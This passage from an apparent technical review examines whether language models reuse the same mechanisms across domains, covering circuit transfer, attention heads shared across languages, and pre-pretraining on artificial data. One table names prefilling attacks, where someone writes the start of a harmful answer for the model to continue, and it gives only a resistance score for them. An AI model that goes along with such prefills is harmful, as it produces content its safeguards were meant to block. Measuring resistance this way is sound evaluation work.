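Wen and colleagues attribute the modest correlation between SST-2 and IMDB, two sets of film reviews, to the extra emotional words in the longer IMDB reviews. They had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, paraphrase both datasets, and found strong correlations between different versions of the same dataset. This fits their explanation, but paraphrases keep the topic, the length and most of the emotional cues, so results on them would probably correlate under almost any explanation. The prompts also contained 64 worked examples for SST-2 but only 24 for IMDB, so the models had less evidence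 on IMDB that the labels were reversed. A better test would shorten the IMDB reviews and use the same number of examples for both datasets.

### Following single facts

Averages over a dataset can also hide differences in timing between its items. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) avoided this by following 230 facts, such as the capital of France, through 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. They asked about each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. The formats serve as the domains here.

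They reasoned that if a model stores a fact once for all purposes, it should be able to use the fact in a new format as soon as it can retrieve the fact in some other format and can cope with the new format in general. If $E$ is the first checkpoint at which the model can do something reliably, then for fact $f$ and format $q$,

$$E(f, q) \le \max\big(E(f, \text{any other format}),\; E(q)\big).$$

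The model counts as handling a format, $E(q)$, once it reliably retrieves at least a quarter of the facts in that format. This serves the same purpose as a control set.

The prediction failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test it, and in 50.3% of cases for a 32B model. As Elhelo and colleagues point out, the successes don't establish shared storage, because a fact can appear in two formats together for unrelated reasons. The failures are better evidence, but they depend on the definition of "reliably". With a stricter threshold, the failure rate for the 32B model fell to 33.5%, on a smaller set of cases. Some formats may also need a stronger memory of the fact than others, so a delay could occur even with a single store. Generating an answer does seem to require more than recognising one, since facts that a model could first produce itself carried over to other formats much more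 often than facts it could first pick from a list. Elhelo and colleagues also ran a more direct test by disabling parts of finished models.

Uneven timing also seems common in larger bodies of text. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* reports that different groups of training data can move from memorisation to generalisation at different times in the same run.

### Do circuits compete for space?

Wen and colleagues explain the swings as competition for limited capacity. In their account, a model learns circuits for shortcuts early, circuits for more general strategies compete with them, and the most recent training data determines which win. The May post describes the two modes as distinct algorithms that run on distinct circuits. The September paper says more cautiously that recent data "may decide" the winner.

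The prompt tests measure only answers, so they can't distinguish this account from one in which both circuits remain intact. Suppose each circuit adds support for its own answer, and the model gives whichever answer has more support. If the log-odds of the right answer over the shortcut's answer fall from +2 to −2, the right answer's relative probability falls from 88% to 12%. A modest change in balance on all 494 sums could therefore look like the loss of an ability. Comparing the activity of the relevant circuits at 2.17, 2.19 and 2.21 trillion tokens would help distinguish the two accounts.

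The effect of model size gives the capacity explanation some support. After training on the same number of tokens, larger models use the better strategy more often. But Wen and colleagues found no advantage for larger models when they compared models after the same amount of computation. Larger models may do better in the first comparison partly because they use more computation per token. The equal-computation comparison isn't entirely fair either, because the larger models had seen less text.

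Their best evidence about the data comes from continuing to train one checkpoint of the 32B model on three selections of text: a random one, one that had favoured the shortcut in the original run, and one that had favoured real arithmetic. With the random selection, the successive-answers score kept swinging. With each of the other two, it settled towards the strategy that the text had favoured. This is good evidence that recent data can control the strategy, at least for this one test. It doesn't show that the circuits compete for space, because the data could also have shifted the balance between two intact circuits.

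A more direct test of capacity varies the size of a model's layers and keeps the training data the same. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Understanding Domain Learning in Language Models Through Subpopulation Analysis*, did this with BERT, shrinking its internal vectors to as little as 10% of their usual size. They trained some models on reviews of five kinds of product and others on one kind, then compared their internal activity. The larger five-product models stored information about each product type much as a set of separate single-product models would. This suggests that extra capacity can go towards domain-specific information as well as mechanisms that several domains share, although the experiment didn't measure strategies.

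### Choosing a checkpoint for further training

Developers normally fine-tune the final checkpoint of a training run. Wen and colleagues used their prompt tests to look for a better starting point. They picked two checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well on the tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did consistently worse, and fine-tuned both in two ways.

| Further training | Test | 4.5 trillion | 4.9 trillion |
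|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GPQA, a set of difficult science questions | 36.3% | 29.8% |
| General instructions, with 1,000 safety examples out of 50,000 | Resistance to prefilling attacks, in which someone writes the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue | 53% | 21% |

The earlier checkpoint therefore generalized better to new situations, as the prompt tests had suggested. It also beat several other checkpoints from around the same time, the final checkpoint of the main stage, and the one after the next training stage. Later training improved results on tasks like those in the fine-tuning data, but not on these two tests.

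This is promising, but two checkpoints are too few to establish that the prompt tests predict the results of fine-tuning. If the tests had no predictive value, the checkpoint with the better score would still win both comparisons about a quarter of the time, and more often if the two outcomes are related. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so the sampling error on the difference could be 3 to 5 points, while the measured gap is 6.5. The gap in resistance to attacks is much larger. Fine-tuning also adds variation, as the 100 versions of BERT showed on HANS. A stronger test would choose ten or more checkpoints with a range of prompt-test scores, fine-tune each several times, and check whether they rank in the same order afterwards.

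*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that later checkpoints can be worse starting points. After instruction tuning, a 1B OLMo model did over 2% worse on several standard tests if it had first trained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. This supports trying earlier checkpoints, but it also means the result at 4.5 trillion tokens may have come partly from less training rather than from a better strategy. Checkpoints from well before 4.5 trillion would help separate these two explanations.

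Wen and colleagues also looked for measures of a model's internal activity and gradients that could identify good checkpoints. The average correlations with performance on the prompt tests ranged from 0.35 to 0.56. But they had picked the best layer for each measure after seeing the results, and a random baseline whose layer was picked the same way reached 0.4. Some measures correlated positively with performance in one layer and negatively in another, so a developer would have to know in advance which layer to use.

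## Does the other domain use the same parts of the network?

A network may use one shared mechanism or two separate ones whether or not its scores in the two domains rise and fall together. Researchers can get more direct evidence by using examples from the source domain to find a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a task. They then check whether the same circuit also works on examples from the target domain.

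### Finding a circuit and testing it elsewhere

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested circuits on many small changes of wording, complexity and domain. One of their tasks uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and the MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process every position separately). An edge joins two nodes if the output of one feeds directly into the other.

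1. Pair each prompt with a counterfactual prompt that lacks the clue. Here a third name replaces the second "John", so the sentence no longer favours Mary over John.
2. Score each edge by how much the model's preference for "Mary" would change if that edge carried the activity from the counterfactual prompt. Large models have about a million edges, too many to test one at a time, so the usual method estimates the effects from gradients.
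3. Average the scores over 600 prompts and keep the top 5% of edges. These form the circuit.
4. Run the model on new prompts with counterfactual activity on every other edge, and measure how much of the preference survives.

The result of the last step is the circuit's faithfulness:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the average difference between the model's raw scores for the right answer ("Mary") and the wrong one ("John"). $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. Suppose that $m$ is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.3 for the circuit. Then

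$$f = \frac{3.3 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = 0.8,$$

so the circuit reproduces 80% of the model's preference. If the same three values in the target domain are 3.0, 0.5 and 1.0 (for the circuit), its faithfulness there is only 0.2.

Faithfulness can exceed 1, because the parts outside the circuit may favour the wrong answer. It can also be negative if the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. When $m(G)$ and $m(\varnothing)$ are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the score becomes unreliable. Rai and colleagues excluded one comparison for this reason, after one circuit scored 0.57 and another 2.49 on the same prompts.

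A low score in the target domain is ambiguous by itself, since some data may be hard to reproduce with any circuit of that size. Rai and colleagues therefore compare the transferred circuit with one from the target domain, on the same test prompts:

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j),$$

where $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the circuits for domains $i$ and $j$, and $D_j$ is the test data for domain $j$. They count the transfer as a failure if this shortfall is larger than chance variation among the 200 test prompts would explain.

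### How often do circuits transfer?

Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four tasks and compared pairs of variants that differed in only one respect. They used GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out tasks that a model performed badly on. This gave 136 pairs.

| Task | Example | Variants | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "… John gave a drink to" (Mary) | 7 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
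| Entity binding | After reading that box D holds a key and box C a rose, name the object in box D (key) | 17 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | "10 + 50 =" (60) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | A repeated list of names with the last one missing | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 32 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Three of the seven pairs that failed in both directions, one in each model, come from replacing names like Mary and John with "Person X" and "Person Y". The transferred circuits fell 8 to 27 percentage points short of the target domain's own circuits, but still reproduced 56% to 79% of the model's preference. The models therefore seem to use partly different connections for names and letters, even though the task and the rest of each sentence are the same.

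Changing domain made much less difference for addition. Llama's circuit for prompts like "10 + 50 =" worked at least as well on questions like "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" as the circuit found on those questions. The circuit found on the questions did about 3 points worse on the "10 + 50 =" prompts than those prompts' own circuit.

The totals count small and large failures the same. No transferred addition circuit fell more than about 3 points short, yet two of the five pairs count as one-way because scores on this task vary so little by chance that even a small shortfall counts as a failure. The threshold also doesn't account for chance differences in the prompts that Rai and colleagues used to find each circuit, and those differences may explain some of the smaller failures.

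### What one-way transfer can mean

One of the largest shortfalls is in entity binding on Qwen. The prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes, and each variant always asks about the box in one position. On questions about the eighth box, the eighth-box circuit scores 0.93 and the first-box circuit only 0.27. Transfer works well in the other direction, with the eighth-box circuit scoring 1.22 on questions about the first box, better than the first-box circuit's 0.80. (The 0.80 comes from the full results, though the main text gives that score as 0.93.)

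Rai and colleagues offer two explanations for one-way transfer. The eighth-box mechanism may contain everything that first-box questions need, plus something extra. Or the two kinds of question may use distinct mechanisms that overlap enough for one circuit to work on both.

Their full results suggest a third possibility, that one of the circuits is poor even in its own domain. Qwen's three-object circuit scores only 0.41 on lists of three objects and 0.44 on lists of eight. The eight-object circuit scores 1.06 on its own lists and 1.55 on lists of three. This counts as one-way transfer, but the three-object circuit was already missing most of what it needed for lists of three. It is therefore best to check a circuit's score in its own domain before drawing conclusions from its failure elsewhere. A poor circuit is a less likely explanation for the first-box result, because that circuit scored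 0.80 on its own questions.

### Why a circuit for mixed data can mislead

An alternative that may seem simpler is to combine data from both domains, find a single circuit and check that it is faithful to each. Rai and colleagues tried this with two tasks that Llama handles in clearly different ways.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
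| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, although neither single-task circuit works well on the other task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% belong to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit, and 2% to neither. So the search had combined two mechanisms, and the faithfulness score did not reveal this. This is possible partly because a circuit with 5% of about a million edges can easily contain both.

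The mixture doesn't have to be balanced. In GPT-2, once sentences about people like Mary and John made up 40% of a mixture with repeated lists, the circuit found on the mixture was as faithful on those sentences as the circuit found on them alone. But the search doesn't always combine the mechanisms. With a cruder estimate of each edge's effect, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

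If a researcher finds a circuit using a mixture of prose and code, the fact that it works on both is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. It is better to find a separate circuit for each domain and test it on the other.

The same problem can arise within one domain if the model handles some examples differently from others. To address this, Rai and colleagues list the edges that contributed most to the answer for each example, group examples with similar lists, and find a circuit for each group. Grouping examples by their edges is more direct than grouping tokens by their gradients, as Michaud and colleagues did.

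When the data contained several tasks, every group held examples from only one of them. The method also separated the variants in all seven pairs that failed to transfer in both directions. For those pairs, 87% to 100% of the examples fell into groups dominated by a single variant, compared with 50% for random groups.

The circuits for these groups were less clear-cut. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants, and in a fifth the pattern was weaker. Random grouping produced such a split in two of the seven. For pairs that transferred one way or both ways, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also had to supply the number of variants. When the method set the number of groups automatically, it typically split two or three variants into ten groups. They therefore treat the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems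 right.

### Why counting shared parts can mislead

Another way to compare two circuits is to count the edges they have in common. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit:

$$J(C_i, C_j) = \frac{|C_i \cap C_j|}{|C_i \cup C_j|}.$$

In Rai and colleagues' results, the median edge overlap between two circuits was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. Two random sets of edges would score about 0.03, so the circuits in all three groups share many edges. Two circuits from separate halves of the same variant's data scored only 0.58, so 0.55 is close to the highest overlap this method could be expected to find. The overlap score doesn't distinguish one-way from two-way transfer.

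Individual cases can be even more misleading. Llama's circuits for addition in symbols and in words have an index of 0.35, yet each works almost perfectly on the other's prompts. Its circuits for names and letters have a slightly higher index, 0.38, but each fails on the other's prompts.

Circuits for unrelated tasks also share many parts, so high overlap doesn't prove a shared mechanism either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. These circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. With the method that Rai and colleagues mainly used, circuits for different tasks had an average index of 0.56. When Li and Subramani used two different methods to find circuits for the same task, the index was only 0.23. An overlap between prose and code therefore means little until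 a researcher has compared it with the overlap between unrelated tasks, using the same method to find the circuits.

The same warning applies to ablation, in which researchers disable the source domain's circuit and see whether performance in the target domain drops, as they have done with attention heads that a model learned from artificial languages. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit did, and by 5.4 points more with the second method. If disabling the prose-copying circuit also stops a model from copying in code, the researcher should check that the model can still do something unrelated, such as addition, because the ablation may have damaged the model in general.

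This is compatible with Rai and colleagues' finding that the addition circuit is useless for entity binding, because the two tests are different. Rai and colleagues keep only the circuit, so it can fail because a few task-specific connections are missing. Li and Subramani remove whole components, including large MLP blocks that many tasks need, so performance on other tasks drops too.

Li and Subramani found more task-specific circuits when they built them from individual neurons in the MLP blocks. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task far more than disabling another task's circuit did. But these circuits varied greatly from one prompt to the next. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in a single prompt's circuit were in the circuits of at least half of the task's prompts, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and blocks. Low neuron overlap between two domains could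 therefore reflect this variation between prompts rather than a difference between the domains.

### Heads can change while the algorithm stays the same

The part of a network that does a particular job can also change during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for four simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They looked most closely at the sentences about Mary and John. In a fully trained 160-million-parameter model, the circuit for these sentences works in three steps.

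1. Some heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" appears twice.
2. A second group uses this to steer later heads away from "John".
3. A third group copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the end of the sentence, while other heads lower the score of "John".

One of the heads that copied the name began doing so after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. In another task, the model must continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The main head for finding the next item in a sequence lost that role near the end of training, just as another head took it over. The model's performance stayed stable because other heads made up for the losses.

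To find out whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each of the three steps mattered at successive checkpoints. They ablated the heads responsible for a step and compared the effect with the effect of ablating everything that could have influenced the same point in the circuit. The expected heads generally accounted for over half of the effect, and for over 70% in the last step. These shares stayed stable once the circuit had formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The set of components in the circuits kept changing, though, sometimes considerably even late in training.

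A circuit found at one checkpoint may fail at another even if the model still uses the same strategy. Researchers comparing domains throughout training should find the circuits again at each checkpoint, and compare both which parts they contain and what those parts do. If the model uses the same three-step algorithm for prose and code but with different heads, knowing the algorithm would help predict its answers in both domains, but damaging the prose heads might not affect its answers on code.

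These results come from simple tasks and a single family of models, and Tigges and colleagues warn that results may differ on more complex tasks. They also looked for the steps of an algorithm they already knew, so they could have missed a second mechanism that handled some of the sentences, like the early shortcut that Wu and colleagues found in a model with near-perfect accuracy.

Li and Subramani found that in OLMo-2 1B, circuits for different prompts of the same task shared the most parts during the first 32 billion tokens of training and fewer later. Two domains could therefore seem to use increasingly different parts of the network when the circuits within each domain are also becoming more varied.

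### Attention heads shared between languages

Switching between languages is a larger change of domain than switching between names and letters. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that retrieve information from a long text in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans. They hid a sentence in Wikipedia text in the same language, such as one recommending that visitors to Beijing walk in Chaoyang Park and have an espresso, and asked the model about it. They recorded which heads attended most to each word of the hidden sentence as the model wrote that word in its answer. They counted a head as a retrieval head if it did this for at least 1% of the sentence's tokens on average.

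| Model | Retrieval heads | Shared by all five languages | Found in one language only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 203 | 57.6% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 183 | 45.9% | 12.0% |
| Phi 3.5 3B | 212 | 41.5% | 25.9% |

The languages shared far more heads than chance would produce. In Qwen, each language used about 160 of the model's 784 heads on average, and all five had 117 in common. If the languages had used heads independently, all five would be expected to share less than one.

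The exact percentages are less certain, because the 1% threshold is low and Patel and colleagues used only three hidden sentences, which they translated automatically. Several translations contain the same words, including "Espresso" and "Chaoyang", so a head could count as shared by German and Swahili because it copied those words. Copying is less likely to explain the heads that all five languages share, because the Chinese sentences don't contain these words in Latin letters.

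When Patel and colleagues disabled the top 25 retrieval heads for each language in Llama, accuracy on a reasoning test in that language fell by an average of 17 points, compared with 4 when they disabled random heads. But they didn't disable one language's heads and test another language, so the experiment doesn't test transfer between languages. A direct test would disable the top German heads that Swahili doesn't use, then the ones both languages use, and measure performance in each language.

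Patel and colleagues also identified heads that connect words in an answer to evidence in a different language. Disabling 25 of these reduced Llama's average accuracy on mathematics problems from 61% to 7%, although each problem and its answer were in the same language. The heads may be necessary for writing coherent text in general, rather than part of a reasoning mechanism that all languages share. In Qwen, disabling them often made the model write incoherent text. Among the German questions examined on the reasoning test, incoherent text accounted for 64% of the errors, compared with 13% when retrieval heads were disabled. A control task with very short answers could help to check this explanation.

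### From English hospital notes to Spanish case reports

In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) trained models to assign diagnosis codes to one set of medical notes, then examined the same weights on another set. A model writes each code one character at a time, so every choice is a single token. The most informative choice is the character that separates a code from a similar one the model has already mentioned, such as the 9 in N18.9 when the model has already mentioned N18.1.

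Saha Roy looked for the heads behind a choice by copying the heads' activity into a run on another patient's note, where the model favoured a different code, and measuring how much of the original choice returned. This recovery score has the same form as faithfulness. It is 0 if nothing returns and 1 if the selected heads restore the choice as well as all the heads together. In Qwen3-14B, eight of the 1,600 heads had a recovery score of 0.69 for choices between similar codes, while eight random heads scored 0.

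Saha Roy then trained two smaller models on Qwen3-14B's written reasoning about 493 English hospital notes. Some versions learned only from the text, while others also learned to attend to the same passages as Qwen3-14B when choosing a code. Saha Roy tested all of them, without further training, on Spanish case reports with a different list of codes. The table gives the recovery scores of each model's top 40 heads on the Spanish reports.

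| Model | Before training | Trained on text | Trained on text and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.89–0.92 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.80–0.81 |

The effect of the attention training therefore carried over to Spanish. For SmolLM3-3B, it was about as large as on the English notes, where recovery rose from 0.48 with text alone to 0.77. For Qwen3-4B, translating the Spanish reports into English barely changed the advantage, so the change of language doesn't seem to have weakened it.

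The attention training did not detectably improve coding accuracy on the English notes, so an ordinary test would have missed the effect. Saha Roy also applied versions of the training method to other tasks, without the same benefit. Compared with text alone, recovery was no higher for question answering and slightly lower for programming.

The Spanish test doesn't establish that the models used the same heads in both languages. The models' weights were unchanged, but Saha Roy ranked each model's heads again on 50 Spanish reports before measuring recovery. The results show that a small group of heads can determine the choice in Spanish, but that group may differ from the English one. Copying the activity of the top English heads into runs on Spanish reports would test this directly.

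Saha Roy selected heads in Qwen3-4B for the choice of a code's first letter using Spanish reports, then reused the selection on English hospital notes. These heads also attended more to the relevant evidence in the English notes if the model had received the attention training. This is some evidence that the same heads do similar work in both languages, but it shows only what they attend to, not how much they contribute to the choice of letter.

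## Does a mechanism learned from artificial data carry over to text?

Two natural domains usually share some vocabulary, as the German and Swahili sentences with "Espresso" did, so a head that works in both may only be copying shared words. Artificial data can avoid this problem. Researchers generate strings of meaningless symbols that exercise one skill, train a new model on them briefly, which they call pre-pretraining, and then train it on text as usual. The symbols can't teach the model any words or facts, so if it then learns text faster, the benefit must come from something more abstract, such as a way of matching related symbols, or from a better starting point for training.

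### Why brackets resemble sentences

In a bracket language, every opening bracket has a matching closing one, and pairs can be nested, as in `([{}])`. Sentences contain similar nesting. In "The dog that the cats chase barks", the pair "cats" and "chase" comes between the singular "dog" and its verb, "barks". To predict "barks", a model has to keep track of "dog" while it processes the words in between, much as it has to keep track of an open round bracket while it processes square ones.

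Brackets can also cross, as in `([{])}`, where the curly pair opens inside the other two and closes outside them. Crossing is less common in language but does occur. In "Anna and Ben ordered tea and coffee, respectively", the link between Anna and tea crosses the link between Ben and coffee.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, generated crossing strings with 64 types of bracket. At most steps, their program opens a random bracket half the time and closes one of the open types otherwise. After `([{`, each of the three matching closing brackets therefore has a probability of 1/6, and the other 61 have a probability of zero. A model must track which types are open to predict these probabilities correctly.

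Let $o_i(t)$ and $c_i(t)$ be the number of opening and closing brackets of type $i$ among the first $t$ symbols. A crossing string of length $N$ is valid if, for every type,

$$c_i(t) \le o_i(t) \text{ for all } t, \qquad c_i(N) = o_i(N).$$

A model can check a string with crossing brackets by keeping a separate count for each bracket type. Nested strings are harder because the model also has to track which unclosed bracket opened last. Theoretical work suggests that when transformers can express a rule by counting, the rule they learn is more likely to work on longer strings. Hu and colleagues therefore expected crossing brackets to be the best preparation for text, because they contain long-range dependencies but are simple enough to learn reliably.

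### How much did brackets help?

Hu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 160 million parameters on several artificial languages, then on about 665 million tokens of web text. For each language, they tried several lengths for this first phase of training and used the best one. They tested grammar with BLiMP, the collection of sentence pairs that Manna and colleagues used.

| First phase | Example | Loss on web text | Grammar test |
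|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing brackets | `([{])}` | 3.741 | 71.8% |
| Nested brackets, 64 types | `([{}])` | 3.743 | 71.9% |
| More web text | | 3.754 | 71.0% |
| Nested brackets, one type | `((()))` | 3.760 | 71.7% |
| None | | 3.780 | 71.0% |
| Copied strings | `123123` | 3.792 | 71.4% |
| Random integers | | 3.798 | 71.2% |
| Random binary strings | | 3.810 | 71.2% |

Crossing brackets lowered the loss by 0.039, and the model trained on them first predicted 99.8% of the test documents better than the model with no first phase. The reported uncertainty on each loss is about 0.016, so crossing brackets may not really be better than nested ones. They do seem more efficient, since they worked best after 500 training steps, compared with about 1,000 for nested brackets. The grammar scores are weaker evidence because they are all within a percentage point of each other.

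Random strings raised the loss, so whether a first phase helps depends on what it contains. But more web text produced two-thirds of the improvement that crossing brackets did, so some of the benefit may come from the extra training rather than from anything specific to brackets.

Copied strings didn't lower the loss either, although induction heads copy from context. On passages that repeat a list of words, copied strings did lower the loss, from 3.39 to 3.34, but crossing brackets lowered it further, to 3.30. An obvious resemblance between two tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how much training on one will help with the other.

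Hu and colleagues also trained a model with a billion parameters on 1.63 billion tokens of text. A model that started with crossing brackets reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens, including about 30 million tokens of brackets. The saving was

$$1 - \frac{1.10}{1.63} \approx 33\%.$$

A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, and this model was trained on fewer than two, so the percentage saved could be quite different in a full-length run.

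Hu and colleagues tried first phases of bracket training lasting 500 to 4,000 steps, or about 30 to 260 million tokens. Each bracket language had a best length, beyond which more training raised the loss on text, probably because the weights became too specialised.

### Does the matching rule matter?

Bracket strings also have simpler patterns that a model could learn, such as how often each symbol appears or which symbols tend to appear next to each other. To test whether these patterns explain the benefit, Hu and colleagues built three imitations of the crossing-bracket data. The first matched only the frequencies of single symbols, the second also matched the frequencies of pairs, and the third also matched the frequencies of three-symbol sequences. None followed the rule that every bracket must close.

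All three imitations helped less than real crossing brackets. The one that matched sequences of three symbols helped most and the one that matched single symbols helped least, so short-range patterns seem to matter, but they don't account for the whole benefit.

This supports the idea that long-range structure helps, but the structure may not need to resemble grammar. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried simple tasks such as sorting a sequence or removing repeated symbols, so that 1 2 2 becomes 1 2. Training on removing repeats improved later learning of both Wikipedia text and Java code. When they shuffled the symbols in their artificial data, the benefit on a set of algorithmic tests disappeared, so that benefit also depended on the order of the symbols.

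*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) similarly compares crossing brackets, tasks without a grammar and extra text. As the title indicates, the benefit persists in larger models, but not because the model has learned a preference for grammatical structure. The similarity between brackets and sentences may therefore not explain why the experiment works, though it is a reasonable motivation for trying it.

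### Are the bracket heads still in use?

Hu and colleagues disabled attention heads to test whether the model still uses what it learned from brackets when it processes text. This can't be inferred from a lower loss on text.

1. They trained a model on crossing brackets.
2. They looked for the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. A pruning algorithm removed heads while keeping the loss on brackets as low as possible.
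3. They trained the full model on web text, with all heads active and free to change.
4. They kept only the bracket heads and disabled the rest, replacing each disabled head's output with its average.
5. They repeated this last step with the opposite half of the heads, and with random halves.

The model predicted text better with only the bracket heads than with the opposite half or random halves of its heads, and it also did better on the grammar test. The difference from random halves was far larger than chance would explain. The model did best with all its heads, so the others contributed too.

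This is good evidence that the model reused parts it had developed for brackets. It is weaker evidence that those parts still did the same computation, because training on text could have changed what they computed. Tigges and colleagues saw attention heads in a Pythia model gain and lose roles during ordinary training.

Some heads may also be important in any transformer because of their position, for example in an early layer. To check this, one could train a model on text alone from the same initial weights, then keep only the same half of its heads. If those heads were just as important in that model, the bracket training would not explain their importance.

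On the grammar test, accuracy with only the bracket heads active fell much more on word forms than on sentence structure and meaning, which fits the idea that these heads mainly handle structure. But the bracket phase also improved the model's accuracy on word forms, so at least some of the benefit must have come through other parts of the network.

A more direct test would start with what individual attention heads do on brackets. Suppose one head attends from each closing bracket to the matching opening bracket. Researchers could check whether it also attends from "barks" to "dog", then disable it and test verb agreement. If the model began to fail on "The dog that the cats chase barks" but not on "The dog barks", that would be much better evidence of a shared computation.

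### An earlier test with heads of known function

*Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (Lindemann, Koller and Titov, 2024) came closer to such a test. The researchers took T5, a language model already trained on text, and taught it to rearrange English sentences according to coded instructions. For example, an instruction about objects could turn "Mary saw a cat" into "a cat Mary saw". Some attention heads learned to look up the right instruction. When the model processed "cat", the object, these heads attended to the instruction for objects.

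Lindemann and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on ten new combinations of these operations, replacing the instructions with a set of numbers that the model learned during training. Preventing the relevant heads from attending to those numbers lowered accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points, while doing the same to randomly chosen look-up heads lowered it by less than one point. The researchers could also work out most of the correct instructions from the learned numbers. These results are strong evidence that the heads still did the same job.

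The evidence was more mixed on realistic tasks with 100 training examples each. The artificial training raised accuracy from 40% to 58% at turning active sentences into passive ones, and from 7% to 11% at rewriting sentences to emphasise an adjective. In both tasks, disabling the look-up heads harmed performance more than disabling random ones. When the task was to emphasise a verb, the training didn't improve accuracy, and the look-up heads mattered no more than others. The heads therefore seemed to matter where the training had helped, as expected if the improvement came from reusing the look-up mechanism.

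The gap between domains was much smaller here than between brackets and text, because the artificial tasks already used English sentences.

### Learning from grids of changing cells

Lee and colleagues used artificial data from cellular automata, which have a less obvious connection to language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, following a rule that determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. Their grids had 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states, and the rule was a small neural network with random weights.

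Lee and colleagues divided each grid into 36 blocks of four cells and turned each block into a token. A sequence of 1,024 tokens shows about 27 successive grids. Every sequence has a new rule, so a model can't memorise the answers and has to work out the rule from the earlier grids and apply it to the next one. Before training the model on text, they replaced the layers that convert tokens to and from its internal form, so it could not carry over anything tied to particular tokens.

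The table gives perplexity for models with 1.6 billion parameters. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, and lower is better. Each first phase used 164 million tokens.

| First phase | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| Automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| Nested brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| General web text | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |
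| Educational web text | 14.66 | 8.16 | 1.89 |

Training first on automata improved perplexity by about 6% on web text, 5% on mathematics and 4% on code, compared with about 4% for crossing brackets in the small models of Hu and colleagues. It also did better than a first phase with 1.6 billion tokens of educational text, almost ten times as much data. The improvement was still about 6% in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 98 billion tokens of text, so the benefit is unlikely to be just a brief head start.

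The gains on reasoning tests were smaller. With 32 attempts at each problem, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether training on automata helped only by leaving the weights at a better scale. In a model with 400 million parameters, training on automata first lowered perplexity from 17.83 to 16.32. Starting instead from random weights with the same simple statistics as the trained ones lowered it only to 17.77, which is 4% of the improvement from automata. Weights set by a formula that imitates common attention patterns did no better. Jiang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by shuffling the weights within each layer after training on artificial data. This removed most of the benefit on their algorithmic tests, even though the values of the weights were unchanged.

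### Which parts carry the benefit?

Lee and colleagues next reset different parts of the model after the automaton phase and trained it on text or code. Resetting the attention layers hurt performance the most in both cases. Other parts mattered less. Keeping the MLP blocks and the layers that rescale activity made the model worse at web text but had almost no effect on code. Those parts may have learned details of the automata that interfere with language.

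Jiang and colleagues found a different pattern, in which attention layers were more important for pure code but MLP blocks were more important for ordinary language. They used other artificial tasks with much shorter sequences, of at most 128 tokens, which may have changed where the model stored useful information. Both studies found that attention layers help with code, but the role of the MLP blocks in language is unclear.

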